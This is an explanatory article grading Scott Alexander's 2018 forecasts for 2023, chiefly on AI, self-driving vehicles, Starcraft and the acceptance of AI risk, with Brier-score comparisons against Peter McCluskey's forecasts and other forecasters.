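# Scott Alexander's 2018 predictions about AI for 2023, and how they came out

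## What Alexander predicted in 2018 and how such a forecast is graded

Scott Alexander is the pen name of an American psychiatrist who writes about medicine, politics and artificial intelligence (AI). He started the blog Slate Star Codex in 2013 and its successor, Astral Codex Ten, in 2021. On 15 February 2018, the first blog's fifth anniversary, he published *Five More Years*, a forecast for the next five years, and promised to grade it on 15 February 2023. He had made one-year lists of predictions since 2014 but had come to think they were of limited use, because little changes in a year and most of what does is hard to state in a checkable way. He published his grades on 20 February 2023 in "Grading My 2018 Predictions For 2023", together with new predictions for 2028.

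AI in early 2018 was strong at narrow tasks. DeepMind's program AlphaGo had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in 2017. Programs could also translate passably, but they soon became incoherent when writing at length. OpenAI did not release the first of its GPT language models, which are trained to predict text, until June 2018. Self-driving cars seemed closer to everyday use. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, recalled in a review of 2018 that Waymo, a sister company of Google, had promised a full public launch for that year.

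### The form of the forecast

Alexander's 2018 forecast covers subjects from European politics to Bitcoin, genetics and space travel, starting with AI. For nearly every subject, he first makes claims in prose without probabilities, then gives a numbered list of predictions with a probability for each. The two parts can differ in tone even where they overlap. In the AI prose, he says flatly that there will be no "Truckpocalypse", a mass replacement of truck drivers, before 2023, but in the list he gives a 10% chance that self-driving trucks will have replaced at least one driver in twenty. Only the 70 numbered predictions, seven of which concern AI, can be scored numerically.

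| No. | Prediction for 15 February 2023 | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary people can order a ride in a self-driving car in one or more US cities | 80% |
| 2 | The same in at least five of the ten largest US cities | 30% |
| 3 | Self-driving trucks have replaced at least 5% of US truck drivers | 10% |
| 4 | A self-driving car is on sale to ordinary buyers for under $100,000 | 30% |
| 5 | AI beats a top human player at the strategy game Starcraft | 70% |
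| 6 | The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) still exists | 80% |
| 7 | AI risk as a field feels more / equally / less widely accepted than in 2018 | 50% / 40% / 10% |

MIRI is a nonprofit in Berkeley that studies how advanced AI could do catastrophic harm, and "AI risk" means both that concern and the field around it. The predictions are not independent. Prediction 2 can come true only if prediction 1 does, so its probability must be lower, and four of the seven depend on progress in automated driving.

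Alexander rarely explained his numbers, but he explained one in the comments under the post, when a reader offered to bet on Donald Trump's re-election at odds that Alexander's 20% made attractive. Alexander listed three reasons Trump might not run in 2020 (ill health, scandal or impeachment, or anything else) and gave each a 10–15% chance, which left about a 66% chance that Trump would run. He put Trump's chance of winning, if he ran, at 35–40%. Multiplying the two gives about 25%, which Alexander rounded down to 20% because he was using coarse steps.

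### Dates, words and outcomes

Someone grading such a list first settles the date and the meaning of the words, then resolves each prediction (decides whether the event happened), and then scores the probabilities. The grader looks for lessons last, because anyone who starts with the lessons will tend to read each ambiguous phrase in whatever way suits those lessons.

The date is the easy part of grading, but it can decide whether a prediction comes true. Alexander gave 30% to the prediction that NASA's new rocket, the Space Launch System, would send an Orion capsule around the moon. The rocket launched on 16 November 2022, after several postponements, and Orion flew around the moon without a crew. Another three-month delay would have made the prediction false. A fixed date also excludes later news. Alexander graded his predictions for 2019 in April 2020, during the pandemic, but judged each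 one as of 31 December 2019, according to the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2020), which reads his posts aloud.

Vague wording causes more trouble. Commoncog's *Five Takeaways on Predictions* gives the example of a political scientist who wrote that something "may" happen and set no deadline, so nobody could check the prediction. Alexander's numbered predictions mostly avoid this, but some are loosely worded. He gave a 1% chance that the Supreme Court would have "substantially overturned" *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 decision that made abortion a constitutional right. When he later made a similar prediction, an Astral Codex Ten reader pointed out that by some standards the Court had already overturned *Roe* in *Casey*, the 1992 decision that kept the right but allowed more restrictions on it. The ambiguity turned out not to matter, because in June 2022 the Court ended the constitutional right altogether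 in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, which counts as "substantially" overturning *Roe* on any reading.

Other predictions remain unresolved. Alexander gave a 5% chance that a bioengineering project would kill at least five thousand people, and whether one did depends on where COVID-19 came from and what kind of laboratory work counts as bioengineering. In his yearly lists, he threw out predictions whose outcomes he could not determine. Guessing instead can change the total score a good deal when the stated probability is near 0 or 100%.

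Astral Codex Ten Scene Wiki's *Roe vs. Wade*, a page of an unofficial index that reproduces passages from Alexander's posts, preserves his own grades for the US political predictions. He counted *Roe* as overturned, and he marked as a miss his 70% prediction that some state would approve single-payer health care, in which one public insurer covers everyone.

Space went worse than Alexander expected, apart from Orion. He had given even odds that SpaceX would put its giant rocket, then called BFR and now Starship, into orbit. SpaceX had not attempted a full launch by the grading date. Eight years after making his own forecasts in January 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote that Starship still had not reached orbit. SpaceX had not sent anyone around the moon either. Before NASA's first crewed Orion flight, GMoromisato, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, noted that no human had been that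 far from Earth in over 50 years.

Two other predictions are easy to grade. Vladimir Putin still governed Russia, and in mid-February 2023 the forecasting site Metaculus put his chance of keeping power at 90%, according to *2023 prediction evaluations*. Bitcoin was trading above $20,000.

| Prediction | Probability | Happened by 15 February 2023 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Roe v. Wade* substantially overturned | 1% | Yes | 0.98 |
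| A US state approves single-payer health care | 70% | No | 0.49 |
| SpaceX launches BFR to orbit | 50% | No | 0.25 |
| SpaceX sends a man around the moon | 50% | No | 0.25 |
| Orion capsule sent around the moon | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| Putin still in charge of Russia | 70% | Yes | 0.09 |
| Bitcoin above $10,000 | 50% | Yes | 0.25 |

### Scores and calibration

The last column contains the values used to calculate the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. The error for one prediction is (p − o)², where p is the probability given, from 0 to 1, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The Brier score is the average of these errors over all predictions, and a lower score is better. For *Roe* the error is (0.01 − 1)² ≈ 0.98, close to the maximum of 1. For Putin it is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. Squaring penalizes confident mistakes heavily.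 If Alexander had given *Roe* 20%, the error would have been 0.64.

A forecaster who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25, whatever happens. The seven predictions in the table average 0.40, which is much worse, but *Roe* weighs heavily in such a small sample. A fairer sample is all thirteen yes-or-no predictions on US elections and policy that Alexander marked himself. He counted three as having happened: a Democratic victory in 2020 (60%), a state decriminalising hallucinogens in practice (20%), and *Roe*. His marks give a Brier score of 0.22, slightly better than answering 50% every time. *Roe* accounts for a third of the total error, and without it the score falls to 0.16. The set also counts one event twice, since "Republicans win" at 40% and "Democrats win" at 60% are practically the same prediction.

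Alexander says in the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2021) that he makes yearly predictions to train his sense of how much he knows, not to display expertise. He wants to be calibrated, which means that about 70% of the events he gives a 70% chance should happen. In a later essay, excerpted in Astral Codex Ten Scene Wiki's *SpaceX*, he argues that people who often use probabilities are well calibrated, and that the best forecasters' finer distinctions, such as 23% instead of 20%, are informative.

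Alexander's probabilities for the thirteen political predictions implied roughly the right number of events, but he too often favored the wrong ones, a fault that a check on calibration alone can miss. The probabilities add up to 3.4, so a calibrated forecaster would expect three or four of the events to happen, and three did. One of the four events at 20% happened, which is about right, and none of the three at 40% did, which is unremarkable in so small a group. But one of the three at 1% also happened. Someone who knew only that three of the thirteen would happen, and gave each a 23% chance, would have scored 0.18, better than Alexander did.

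His readers argue every year about predictions at 50%, as he mentions in the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022). The problem is that a forecaster's record at 50% depends on phrasing. "SpaceX launches BFR to orbit: 50%" and "SpaceX does not launch BFR to orbit: 50%" express the same belief, but one counts as a hit and the other as a miss. The Brier score is 0.25 either way. Readers can still learn from such a prediction that the forecaster thought an orbital BFR by 2023 was as likely as not.

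The simplest way to grade a prediction with three options, such as the one on AI risk, is to treat each option as a yes-or-no statement and average the three squared errors. Alexander gave 50% to political polarisation getting worse, 30% to its staying the same and 20% to its improving, and he judged that it had stayed the same. The squared errors are 0.25, 0.49 and 0.04, which average 0.26. Putting one third on each option would have averaged 0.22.

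Some forecasters don't use probabilities. Brooks (2023), in *Predictions Scorecard 2023 January 01*, marks his dated predictions about cars, AI and space green where he was right, red where he was too pessimistic and blue where he was too optimistic. This system cannot measure calibration, but it shows the direction of each error, which the Brier score does not.

### What a miss can show

No single outcome can refute a probability unless the forecaster said 0 or 100%. Events with a 1% chance happen once in a hundred times, and the end of *Roe*, to which Alexander gave 1%, could have been one of them. But an outcome can change how much we should trust one forecaster relative to another. Someone who had given the end of *Roe* 20% rated it twenty times as likely as Alexander did, and deserves proportionately more trust afterwards, other things being equal. A long run of such cases settles which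 forecaster is better.

In the grading post, Alexander explains the reasoning behind the missed forecast. He recalls thinking that the Court needed two new Republican appointees, that even they would hesitate to break with precedent, that they would leave some token part of *Roe* standing, and that the process would take more than five years. Four hurdles with a one-in-three chance each multiply to about 1%, but only if they are independent. These were not, because a president and a Senate able to seat two justices could choose ones who were willing to overturn *Roe*, and quickly.

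Comparing forecasters on the same questions helps separate bad judgement from hard questions. The investor Peter McCluskey put his own probabilities on much of Alexander's list in 2018 and reported the results in *5 Year Predictions* (Bayesian Investor, 2023). Like Alexander, he gave only a 1% chance that *Roe* would be overturned. That two careful people made the same extreme error suggests a shared blind spot more than personal carelessness. On the nine yes-or-no policy predictions that both men made, McCluskey scores 0.27 and Alexander 0.28 under Alexander's grading of the outcomes, a negligible difference. Over the whole list, McCluskey judged that he had done a bit worse than Alexander.

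Scores on different lists of predictions can't be compared directly, because the questions differ in difficulty. A former prediction-market trader, commenting on *How feasible is long range forecasting*, notes that the sun will almost certainly exist in ten years, but nobody can predict a coin flip that far ahead. Alexander's 1% chance of a state seceding was an easy prediction, but five-year political questions are generally hard. Farnam Street's *The truth is that prediction is hard often impossible* quotes Philip Tetlock, the psychologist best known for measuring experts' forecasts, and a co-author, who wrote that most experts do only marginally better at that range than "dart-throwing chimps".

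Readers usually judge a forecaster by one memorable prediction rather than the whole record. Alexander has said that if Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist known for his doubts about AI, dismissed 50 possible advances and 49 of them failed to arrive, people would remember the one that did. The 2018 forecast could be judged the same way. Alexander himself was proudest of having raised the possibility that AI would produce stories and images on request, and least proud of his prediction about *Roe v. Wade*.

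Near the end of the list, Alexander gave a 95% chance that at least one of his predictions would prove "horrendously wrong", on the level of the legendary remark that the world had a market for only five computers. His prediction about *Roe* fits that description. But the 95% is hard to reconcile with his other numbers. He gave twelve other predictions probabilities of at most 5% or at least 95%. If they were independent and he was calibrated, the chance that at least one would go wrong was about 36%. He may also have been counting the predictions he made in prose without probabilities. If not, he already suspected in 2018 that his most confident predictions were less certain than the probabilities he gave them.

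## How the AI and self-driving predictions came out

Alexander's AI predictions did far better than his prediction about *Roe*. Three of the six yes-or-no predictions had come true by 15 February 2023: ordinary people could order a self-driving car in at least one US city, AI had beaten a top Starcraft player, and MIRI still existed. The Starcraft prediction would be false on a strict reading. The three that failed all needed automated driving to spread quickly, and Alexander had given each of them a probability of 30% or less.

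### Self-driving cars

The 80% prediction came true in greater Phoenix, and one city was enough. Waymo opened its driverless service there to the public in October 2020, at first only in suburbs such as Chandler and Tempe, and added downtown Phoenix in late 2022. Riders paid a fare and could book at any hour. The cars stayed inside a fixed service area and did not take public riders on freeways.

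San Francisco had a more restricted service. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, began offering the public driverless rides in February 2022 and charging for them that June. Riders had to join a waiting list. The state's permit allowed paid rides only in part of the city, between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at no more than 30 miles per hour, and not in heavy rain or fog. Waymo also had driverless cars in San Francisco, but only selected riders could use them.

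People disagree about when Phoenix first counted as having a self-driving ride service. EVMagz (2026), a trade site, dates Waymo's launch there to 2020. In *Self driving car bets* (2023), the loser of a 2016 bet that such services would reach ten US cities by July 2023 names Phoenix in 2022 as the first that might have met the bar. The dates probably differ because Waymo started in the suburbs, and both fall before Alexander's deadline. Brooks later wrote that companies had not deployed any self-driving cars, despite the impression they tried to give. He has a point, because remote staff help the cars when they get stuck. But Alexander asked whether an average person could hail a self-driving car, and in Phoenix anyone with the app could order one that arrived with nobody at the wheel.

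Prediction 2, which Alexander gave a 30% chance, required the same in five of the ten largest cities. Phoenix was the only one of the ten with such a service on the grading date (San Francisco is too small to be on the list), so the prediction was clearly false.

Waymo reached five of the ten largest US cities three years later. It launched in Dallas, Houston and San Antonio on 24 February 2026, according to CultureMap San Antonio's *San Antonio riders can now hail self-driving Waymo robotaxis* (2026), and it already served Phoenix and Los Angeles. All five are among the nine largest, so the count does not depend on which city ranks tenth. But an average person in Texas could not yet be sure of getting a ride. Waymo said in *Ready to Ride* (2026) that it would invite selected riders from the tens of thousands who had downloaded its app, and open the service to everyone later in the year.

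Waymo soon suspended its San Antonio service for five months, after an empty car drove into a flooded street in April and was swept away. In May, after a downpour stranded another car in Atlanta, Waymo took all 3,791 of its vehicles nationwide out of service and brought them back gradually over the summer, starting with drier markets such as Phoenix. When San Antonio's service resumed in September, it had a few dozen cars and a waiting list, as CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026) reports.

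Waymo opened its Dallas service to everyone on 4 August, as it announced in *From the road* (2026), a series of short company posts. San Antonio and San Diego followed on 14 October, according to a later post. With Phoenix and Los Angeles, that made five large cities where anyone could hail a ride, even without Houston. Prediction 2 therefore came true three years late if invited riders count, and about three years and eight months late if the service has to be open to all.

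Alexander's 30% looks sensible for something that took eight years instead of five. The 2016 bettor had accepted even odds on ten cities by July 2023. Waymo's count of metropolitan areas reached ten in February 2026, more than two and a half years after that deadline.

Prediction 4, also at 30%, was that an average person could buy a self-driving car for under $100,000. The outcome is in doubt because of the name of a Tesla option, "Full Self-Driving", which sold for $15,000 in early 2023. Tesla's cheaper cars cost well under $100,000 with the option included, but the driver had to watch the road throughout and be ready to take over. One day after the grading date, the US road safety regulator announced a recall of about 363,000 Teslas whose Full Self-Driving software could drive straight through a junction from a turn-only lane. Mercedes had just won approval in Nevada for a system that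 lets drivers look away in slow highway traffic, but was not yet selling it in the US.

The rest of the industry was retreating. Brooks noted in January 2023 that Ford and Volkswagen had shut down Argo, their self-driving joint venture, after spending $3.6 billion. Ford had expected to bring the technology to market in 2021. Toyota and Mercedes were among the carmakers that had pulled back from driverless software. Nobody could buy a car that drove itself without supervision, so prediction 4 was false.

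### Trucks and jobs

The US had about 1.8 million drivers of heavy trucks in 2018, so Alexander's prediction about trucks, to which he gave a 10% chance, would have come true only if machines had replaced roughly 90,000 of them. The number of drivers grew to about 2 million by 2022, and the American Trucking Associations, the industry's main lobby, estimated that companies were short of another 78,000. Driverless trucks could still have replaced some drivers while the total grew, but there were hardly any such trucks. TuSimple had sent one along an Arizona highway with nobody on board in December 2021, and a few firms ran driverless deliveries on short fixed routes.

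The written claim that there would be no "Truckpocalypse" was therefore right. So was the broader claim that there would be no obvious sign of large-scale technological unemployment. The pandemic pushed US unemployment to nearly 15% in April 2020, but by January 2023 the rate had fallen to 3.4%, the lowest since 1969. Low unemployment can hide losses in particular occupations, but Alexander had allowed for this, writing that an effect might appear "if you crunch the numbers just right".

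McCluskey, the investor who answered much of Alexander's list in 2018, took a different view of jobs. On his blog Bayesian Investor, he gave a 70% chance of a recession that would push US unemployment above 6%, and expected about half of the people commenting on its causes to blame technology. He also gave an 80% chance that he would come to believe technological unemployment was accelerating. The recession came and unemployment passed 6%, but he had not foreseen the pandemic that caused it. In his 2023 review, he wrote that he had been "very wrong" about the causes. Alexander made no numerical prediction about unemployment, but he better predicted how technology would affect jobs.

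### Starcraft

In Starcraft II, players gather resources, build armies and fight each other in real time. Each player sees only the areas near their own units, whereas Go players see the whole board. They also have to choose among a vast number of actions, often several times a second. DeepMind built a program called AlphaStar to play the game.

In December 2018, AlphaStar played two professionals in private and beat each of them 5–0. One was Dario Wünsch, who plays under the name TLO, and the other was Grzegorz Komincz, who plays as MaNa and was the stronger opponent. DeepMind announced the results in January 2019. The conditions favored the program:

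- Every game used the same map and the same one of the three factions, the Protoss. MaNa specialized in it, but TLO did not.
- AlphaStar could take in everything visible on the map at once, while a human has to move a camera around.
- AlphaStar made fewer actions per minute than MaNa on average, but in battles it had bursts of speed and precision that no human could match.

MaNa then won a live game against a version of AlphaStar that had to use the camera.

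DeepMind removed most of these advantages for a second test in 2019. AlphaStar played anonymously on the European ladder, the public ranking of online players. It played all three factions, with a camera view and a limit on how fast it could act. It reached Grandmaster, the highest league, and ranked above 99.8% of active players.

In November 2019, at a convention held by the game's publisher, Joona Sotala, who plays as Serral and had been world champion in 2018, lost most of his games against AlphaStar. This was the closest AlphaStar came to a match against the best player in the world, but the games were casual exhibitions and Serral was not using his own equipment. DeepMind never staged a formal match like AlphaGo's against Lee Sedol.

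Alexander has described AI's results at Starcraft in two ways. In a passage from a 2022 essay, preserved in Scene Wiki's *DeepMind*, he mentions that DeepMind spent over $1 million training AlphaStar and adds, in the company's defense, that "it won". A year later, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, he checked the forecasts that 352 AI researchers had made in a 2016 survey. Their median date for AI to beat the best human Starcraft players was 2020, and he marked that milestone as not yet reached.

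He gave his reason in a comment on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey on progress in AI*, another attempt to grade the same survey. As far as he knew, AlphaStar could beat 99.8% of players but not the champions, and he had seen no progress since 2019. The grader first marked the milestone as reached but changed the verdict after reading his comment. Another reader objected that DeepMind had deliberately slowed AlphaStar down because it is boring to watch a computer win through speed alone. That reader saw no reason why an unrestricted version could not beat the best humans.

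The two verdicts are compatible because the survey's test was harder than Alexander's. It required a system that could beat the best players at least half the time while working from a video of the screen. Alexander predicted in 2018 only that AI would beat "a top human player". If that means a leading professional, the prediction came true ten months later, when MaNa lost. If it means the best player in the world, the evidence is a handful of casual games against Serral. If the AI has to win consistently under conditions that are fair to humans, the prediction was false.

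The loosest of these readings fits the wording best, because the prediction refers to "a" top player, not "the" top player, and sets no conditions on camera or speed. The prediction should count as true, but someone who had imagined a repeat of AlphaGo's victory could reasonably disagree.

### MIRI and the acceptance of AI risk

MIRI's survival is easy to confirm. Scene Wiki's *MIRI* lists posts by Alexander that mention the institute up to December 2025. In 2021 MIRI was looking for a small town with cheap land where it could build a campus, and Alexander gave a total probability of 60% to its moving to Washington State, New England or somewhere else. In April 2022 its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky announced that he expected AI to kill probably everyone, and fairly soon. Neither episode affects the grade, because the prediction was only that MIRI would exist. Alexander's 80% looks a little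 low, since the institute was 18 years old in 2018.

The prediction about AI risk is harder to grade because it depends on whether the field "subjectively feels" more, equally or less widely accepted to Alexander than in 2018. By 2022 he clearly felt that it was more accepted. In another passage in Scene Wiki, he writes that AI safety had started with "a few weird transhumanists" and grown into a "medium-sized respectable field". He points to safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, researchers at Stanford, Cambridge and Berkeley, and plenty of money from donors. Some of that money disappeared in November 2022 when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been one of the field's large funders, collapsed.

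Researchers outside the field had also become more sympathetic. In the 2022 round of the expert survey, 69% said society should give AI safety research more priority, up from 49% in 2016. The best answer is "more widely accepted", to which Alexander gave a 50% chance.

He also wrote that AI safety would occupy "about the same percent of the public imagination" in 2023 as in 2018. This can be true even if experts grew more concerned. The Pew Research Center found that 37% of US adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in November 2021, 38% in December 2022, and 52% in August 2023. The question covers every kind of worry about AI, not only catastrophe, and the series starts too late for a comparison with 2018. Still, the results suggest that the big shift in opinion came after the grading date of 15 February 2023. The open letter that called for a six-month pause in training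 the most powerful AI systems, which put the subject on front pages, also came later, in March 2023. Alexander's claim was probably about right on the grading date, but clearly wrong a few months later.

### Alexander's score and McCluskey's

McCluskey published his probabilities four days after Alexander and had seen Alexander's numbers, so the two sets are not fully independent. But he disagreed sharply with Alexander about self-driving trucks and about self-driving cars for sale.

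| Prediction | Came true | Alexander | Squared error | McCluskey | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Self-driving rides in one city | Yes | 80% | 0.04 | 80% | 0.04 |
| 2. In five of the ten largest cities | No | 30% | 0.09 | 40% | 0.16 |
| 3. 5% of truck drivers replaced | No | 10% | 0.01 | 60% | 0.36 |
| 4. Self-driving car on sale under $100,000 | No | 30% | 0.09 | 60% | 0.36 |
| 5. AI beats a top Starcraft player | Yes | 70% | 0.09 | 70% | 0.09 |
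| 6. MIRI still exists | Yes | 80% | 0.04 | 90% | 0.01 |
| **Average (Brier score)** | | | **0.06** | | **0.17** |

For the prediction about trucks, Alexander's error is (0.10 − 0)² = 0.01 and McCluskey's is (0.60 − 0)² = 0.36. This prediction and the one about cars for sale account for almost all of the difference between the two men's errors. McCluskey wrote in Bayesian Investor that he did much worse than Alexander on those two predictions and about the same on the others.

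If the Starcraft prediction counts as false, the scores rise to 0.127 for Alexander and 0.237 for McCluskey. The gap between them stays the same because both gave it 70%. If prediction 1 also counts as false, on Brooks's view that no car really drives itself, Alexander scores 0.227 and McCluskey 0.337. Even with both of these harsh readings, Alexander does slightly better than someone who answers 50% to everything.

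Both men expected too much of automated driving. Alexander's probabilities for the four vehicle predictions add up to 1.5 expected successes and McCluskey's to 2.4, but only one came true. Alexander's probabilities for all six predictions add up to 3, and three came true. He also favored the right events, unlike in his political predictions, giving at least 70% to each one that came true and at most 30% to each one that did not.

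McCluskey did better on AI risk, where he gave a 60% chance that acceptance would grow, 30% that it would stay the same and 10% that it would fall. If it grew, the average squared error across the three outcomes is 0.09 for him and 0.14 for Alexander.

Six questions are a small sample, and four of these depended on automated driving. If that technology had advanced fast enough for all four vehicle predictions to come true, Alexander would have scored 0.33 and McCluskey 0.14. The comparison is therefore mostly evidence that Alexander was right to be more doubtful about self-driving vehicles, and much weaker evidence about which of them is the better forecaster of AI.

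## The dispute over whether AI progress was underestimated

None of Alexander's numbered predictions were about programs that write, draw or hold a conversation, which is what most people meant by AI by 2023. He discussed such programs only in one paragraph of prose, so readers who disagree about whether he underestimated AI progress have had to argue over that paragraph.

### The written claims

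Alexander predicted on Slate Star Codex in 2018 that AI would achieve spectacular things, but that nobody would be willing to say they signified anything broader. AI would win at increasingly complicated games, and people would call it a "cool parlor trick". If translation became outstanding (he had first written "flawless" and crossed it out), people would say that language was just a formal system, which a machine could master by brute force without understanding. If AI could make images and even stories to a prompt, everyone would agree that this was totally different from real art. He also predicted that nothing that happened before 2023 would change anyone's mind.

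The claims about translation and images are conditional. Someone who writes "if AI can generate images" is not predicting that it will be able to. The claims about games and people's attitudes are unconditional, so they can simply be judged right or wrong.

| Written claim | Form | Outcome by 15 February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI beats humans at more complicated games | Flat | Right |
| If translation becomes outstanding, people say it needs no understanding | Conditional | Condition roughly met, reaction partly right |
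| If AI makes images and stories, everyone says it is not real art | Conditional | Condition met, reaction mostly right |
| Nobody says the achievements signify anything broader | Flat | Wrong as worded |
| Nothing changes anyone's mind | Flat | Wrong as worded |

The claim about games is the easiest to grade. Besides AlphaStar's wins at Starcraft, an OpenAI program beat the world champions at the team game Dota 2 in 2019, and another program beat professionals at six-player poker. In late 2022, Meta's Cicero ranked in the top tenth of regular players in an online league of Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances. McCluskey had agreed in advance that such wins would mean little. He wrote in Bayesian Investor (2018) that games are designed to be simpler than real life, and that we had already learned most of what we could from games when AI won at Go.

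Image generators met the condition about pictures in 2022, when DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion became available. That August, a picture made with Midjourney won a prize at the Colorado State Fair, and many artists protested that it was not art. In January 2023 three artists sued companies behind image generators. They complained of copying and lost work, though, so they did not regard the generators as a parlor trick.

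On translation, McCluskey had predicted instead that skeptics would point to AI's dumb mistakes, and that only a tiny fraction of them would discuss whether translation is a good test of understanding. That describes much of the debate about language models. In 2022, before OpenAI released GPT-4, Gary Marcus offered to bet that he and a colleague could find many failures of physical and causal reasoning in it within a day, according to a passage in Scene Wiki's *GPT-4*. But other critics argued as Alexander had predicted. The linguist Emily Bender and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots" in 2021, meaning that they string words together without regard to meaning. A reader quoted in Scene Wiki's *DALL-E* combined the two objections, arguing that DALL-E's mistakes came from its lack of an internal model of the world.

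The claims about attitudes use the words "nobody" and "anyone", so one counterexample is enough to refute each of them, and Alexander supplied one himself. In a 2021 exchange preserved on Scene Wiki, a reader called Souf objected that it was "sleight-of-hand" to treat AI's progress as a line leading to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as a person at everything. Alexander replied that he thought the path was "pretty straight". He argued that the same basic method had learned Go, Starcraft, essay writing and music once researchers found a way to apply it to each one.

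Alexander reported that by April 2022, alignment researchers, who study how to make AI pursue the goals its makers intend, had also become more concerned that systems much like the existing ones could be dangerous. Many of them had previously expected dangerous AI to require new discoveries. He named GPT-2 and DALL-E among the reasons for the change.

Alexander may have been exaggerating for effect, and his prediction holds up better if "nobody" means "few prominent commentators". The blogger Nostalgebraist, who writes about language models, was impressed in early 2022 by a DeepMind program that placed around the middle in a human coding contest, but was "not sold that it implies anything big". Douglas Hofstadter, the author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, wrote that June that GPT-3 had no idea what it was talking about. Alexander himself, while arguing against Marcus the same month, admitted that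 an AI able to switch between poetry and chess "still seems like a clever parlor trick".

Opinions changed soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, eleven weeks before the grading date. In an undated comment on Astral Codex Ten, a reader who had long supported the arguments about AI risk "abstractly" described struggling for several days because the danger now felt real. Hofstadter said in mid-2023 that AI's progress terrified him. On the looser reading, Alexander's claim held for almost the whole period and failed within months of its end. The claim also fits badly with his forecast of a 50% chance that AI risk would become more widely accepted, which could hardly happen if nothing changed anyone's mind about what AI's achievements meant.

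### What readers made of it

On the day the predictions came due, a user of The Motte, a forum that grew out of the readership of Slate Star Codex, posted the 2018 forecast and asked how Alexander had done. The user thought many of the technological predictions were too optimistic, especially those about space travel and self-driving vehicles. Another user replied that forecasters in general had missed nearly everything important, and that no one had predicted DALL-E or ChatGPT. A third responded by quoting Alexander's sentence about images and stories, and thought Alexander had "essentially" envisioned both programs, though he may have given them too low a probability.

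He had given them no probability. Alexander deserves some credit for thinking of the possibility, because nobody can assign a probability to something that hasn't occurred to them. But he risked nothing by mentioning it, since his sentence would have looked just as good in 2023 if no such program had existed. If he had made it a numbered prediction, the squared error would have been 0.64 at a probability of 20% and 0.16 at 60%, but nobody can tell which probability he would have chosen.

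The 2018 forecast prepared readers better for robotaxis than for chatbots, and people who think AI progress was underestimated can point to how fast AI's writing improved after early 2018. In 2019, OpenAI's GPT-2 could write several coherent paragraphs. In 2020, people could barely distinguish GPT-3's short news articles from human ones. Much the same method, with more data and computing power, also produced working code.

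Forecasters on Metaculus also appeared surprised by AI progress. In 2022 they expected superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, around 2043, but by about the start of March 2023 they expected it in 2031, as Alexander noted in an essay excerpted in Scene Wiki. He thought they had probably overreacted, but he agreed that the forecast should move earlier. A few weeks later he wrote that AI had progressed faster since 2017 than most people expected.

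The case that people overestimated AI rests on machines that have to act in the physical world. Alexander's commenters in 2018 mostly argued about self-driving vehicles, and several thought he was too cautious or worried about the wrong obstacle:

- kybernetikos found 10% too low for trucks. Highway driving is easier than city driving, trucking companies had money to save, and even a truck that drove itself while its driver slept would reduce the number of drivers needed.
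- Tuna-Fish thought that cars good enough for private buyers would also be good enough for taxis, but put the chance well above 50% that regulation and opposition from existing drivers would keep them off the streets of major cities.
- po8crg expected legal liability to keep self-driving cars out of the taxi business but not out of private garages, because a buyer could agree to accept the risk and a passenger would not.

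Driverless taxis arrived first, the reverse of what po8crg predicted. A taxi company can confine its cars to streets it has mapped and have staff ready to help, while a private buyer expects to drive anywhere. The technology was further from ready than most of the commenters assumed, though they had good reasons to worry about law and insurance.

Brooks made his 2018 predictions because he saw "an immense amount of hype" about self-driving cars, AI and space travel. Five years later he concluded that even he had been too optimistic. His record is useful evidence because he set out to be cautious and still erred in the same direction as the enthusiasts. It is much weaker evidence about language models, which don't have to move or handle physical objects.

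A reader of Astral Codex Ten offered a more general reason for doubt. Technologies often improve slowly, then quickly, then hardly at all. Aircraft went from the Wright brothers' first flyer to the jumbo jet in about sixty years, but half a century later airliners looked much the same and burned less fuel. The reader wrote that AI might level off above human ability, or at "a GPT-7 that can write newspaper articles". Nobody could rule this out from the curve alone, because a curve that later flattens can look the same at first as one that keeps rising. Language models can now do far more than write newspaper articles, so AI did not level off there, though it could still level off at some higher ability.

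### The most important trend

Near the end of his list, Alexander gave an 80% chance that he would "totally miss" the most important trend of the next five years. Grading this prediction requires choosing that trend and then deciding whether he missed it.

The user who opened the thread on The Motte chose Covid, though they conceded it might be more an event than a trend, and thought Alexander had done "okay". Alexander had written that global catastrophic risks would hopefully play no big part before 2023, but that if they did, it would be because somebody did something stupid or awful with infectious diseases. He added that even a small scare would bring a massive, panicky response. That describes some of 2020 rather well, but his two numbered predictions on the subject covered only bioengineering, and he gave no probability for a natural pandemic.

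A commenter answered the complaint on The Motte that "zero people" had predicted a pandemic by citing Wimbledon's insurance. The tennis tournament had paid about $32 million in premiums over 17 years for cover that included pandemics, and received $142 million when it cancelled in 2020. Ignoring the insurer's profit, the commenter roughly calculated that those premiums would be fair if such a disaster struck about once in 78 years, which is about a 6% chance in any five-year period. A 6% forecast in 2018 would have been sensible, but many people would still have said afterwards that the forecaster failed to see Covid coming.

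Inflation and the war in Ukraine were also on that user's list of surprises. Alexander had named Russia among the countries that might have an especially bad half-decade, but had written nothing about inflation. McCluskey, grading himself in Bayesian Investor, recalled expecting prices to rise by less than 10% over the five years. They rose by about 20%, and he thought this mistake could explain all four of his failed financial forecasts.

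In February 2023, Covid was the natural choice for the most important trend, because it had killed millions of people and closed schools and businesses around the world. Many people would now choose AI. Alexander did not "totally" miss either one, since he opened the forecast with AI and described the kind of program that later made AI famous. The 80% prediction is best graded as false, for a squared error of 0.64. A grader could instead mark it true, for an error of 0.04, on the view that he missed Covid because he expected a human blunder and gave no odds on an ordinary pandemic.

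### Larger samples

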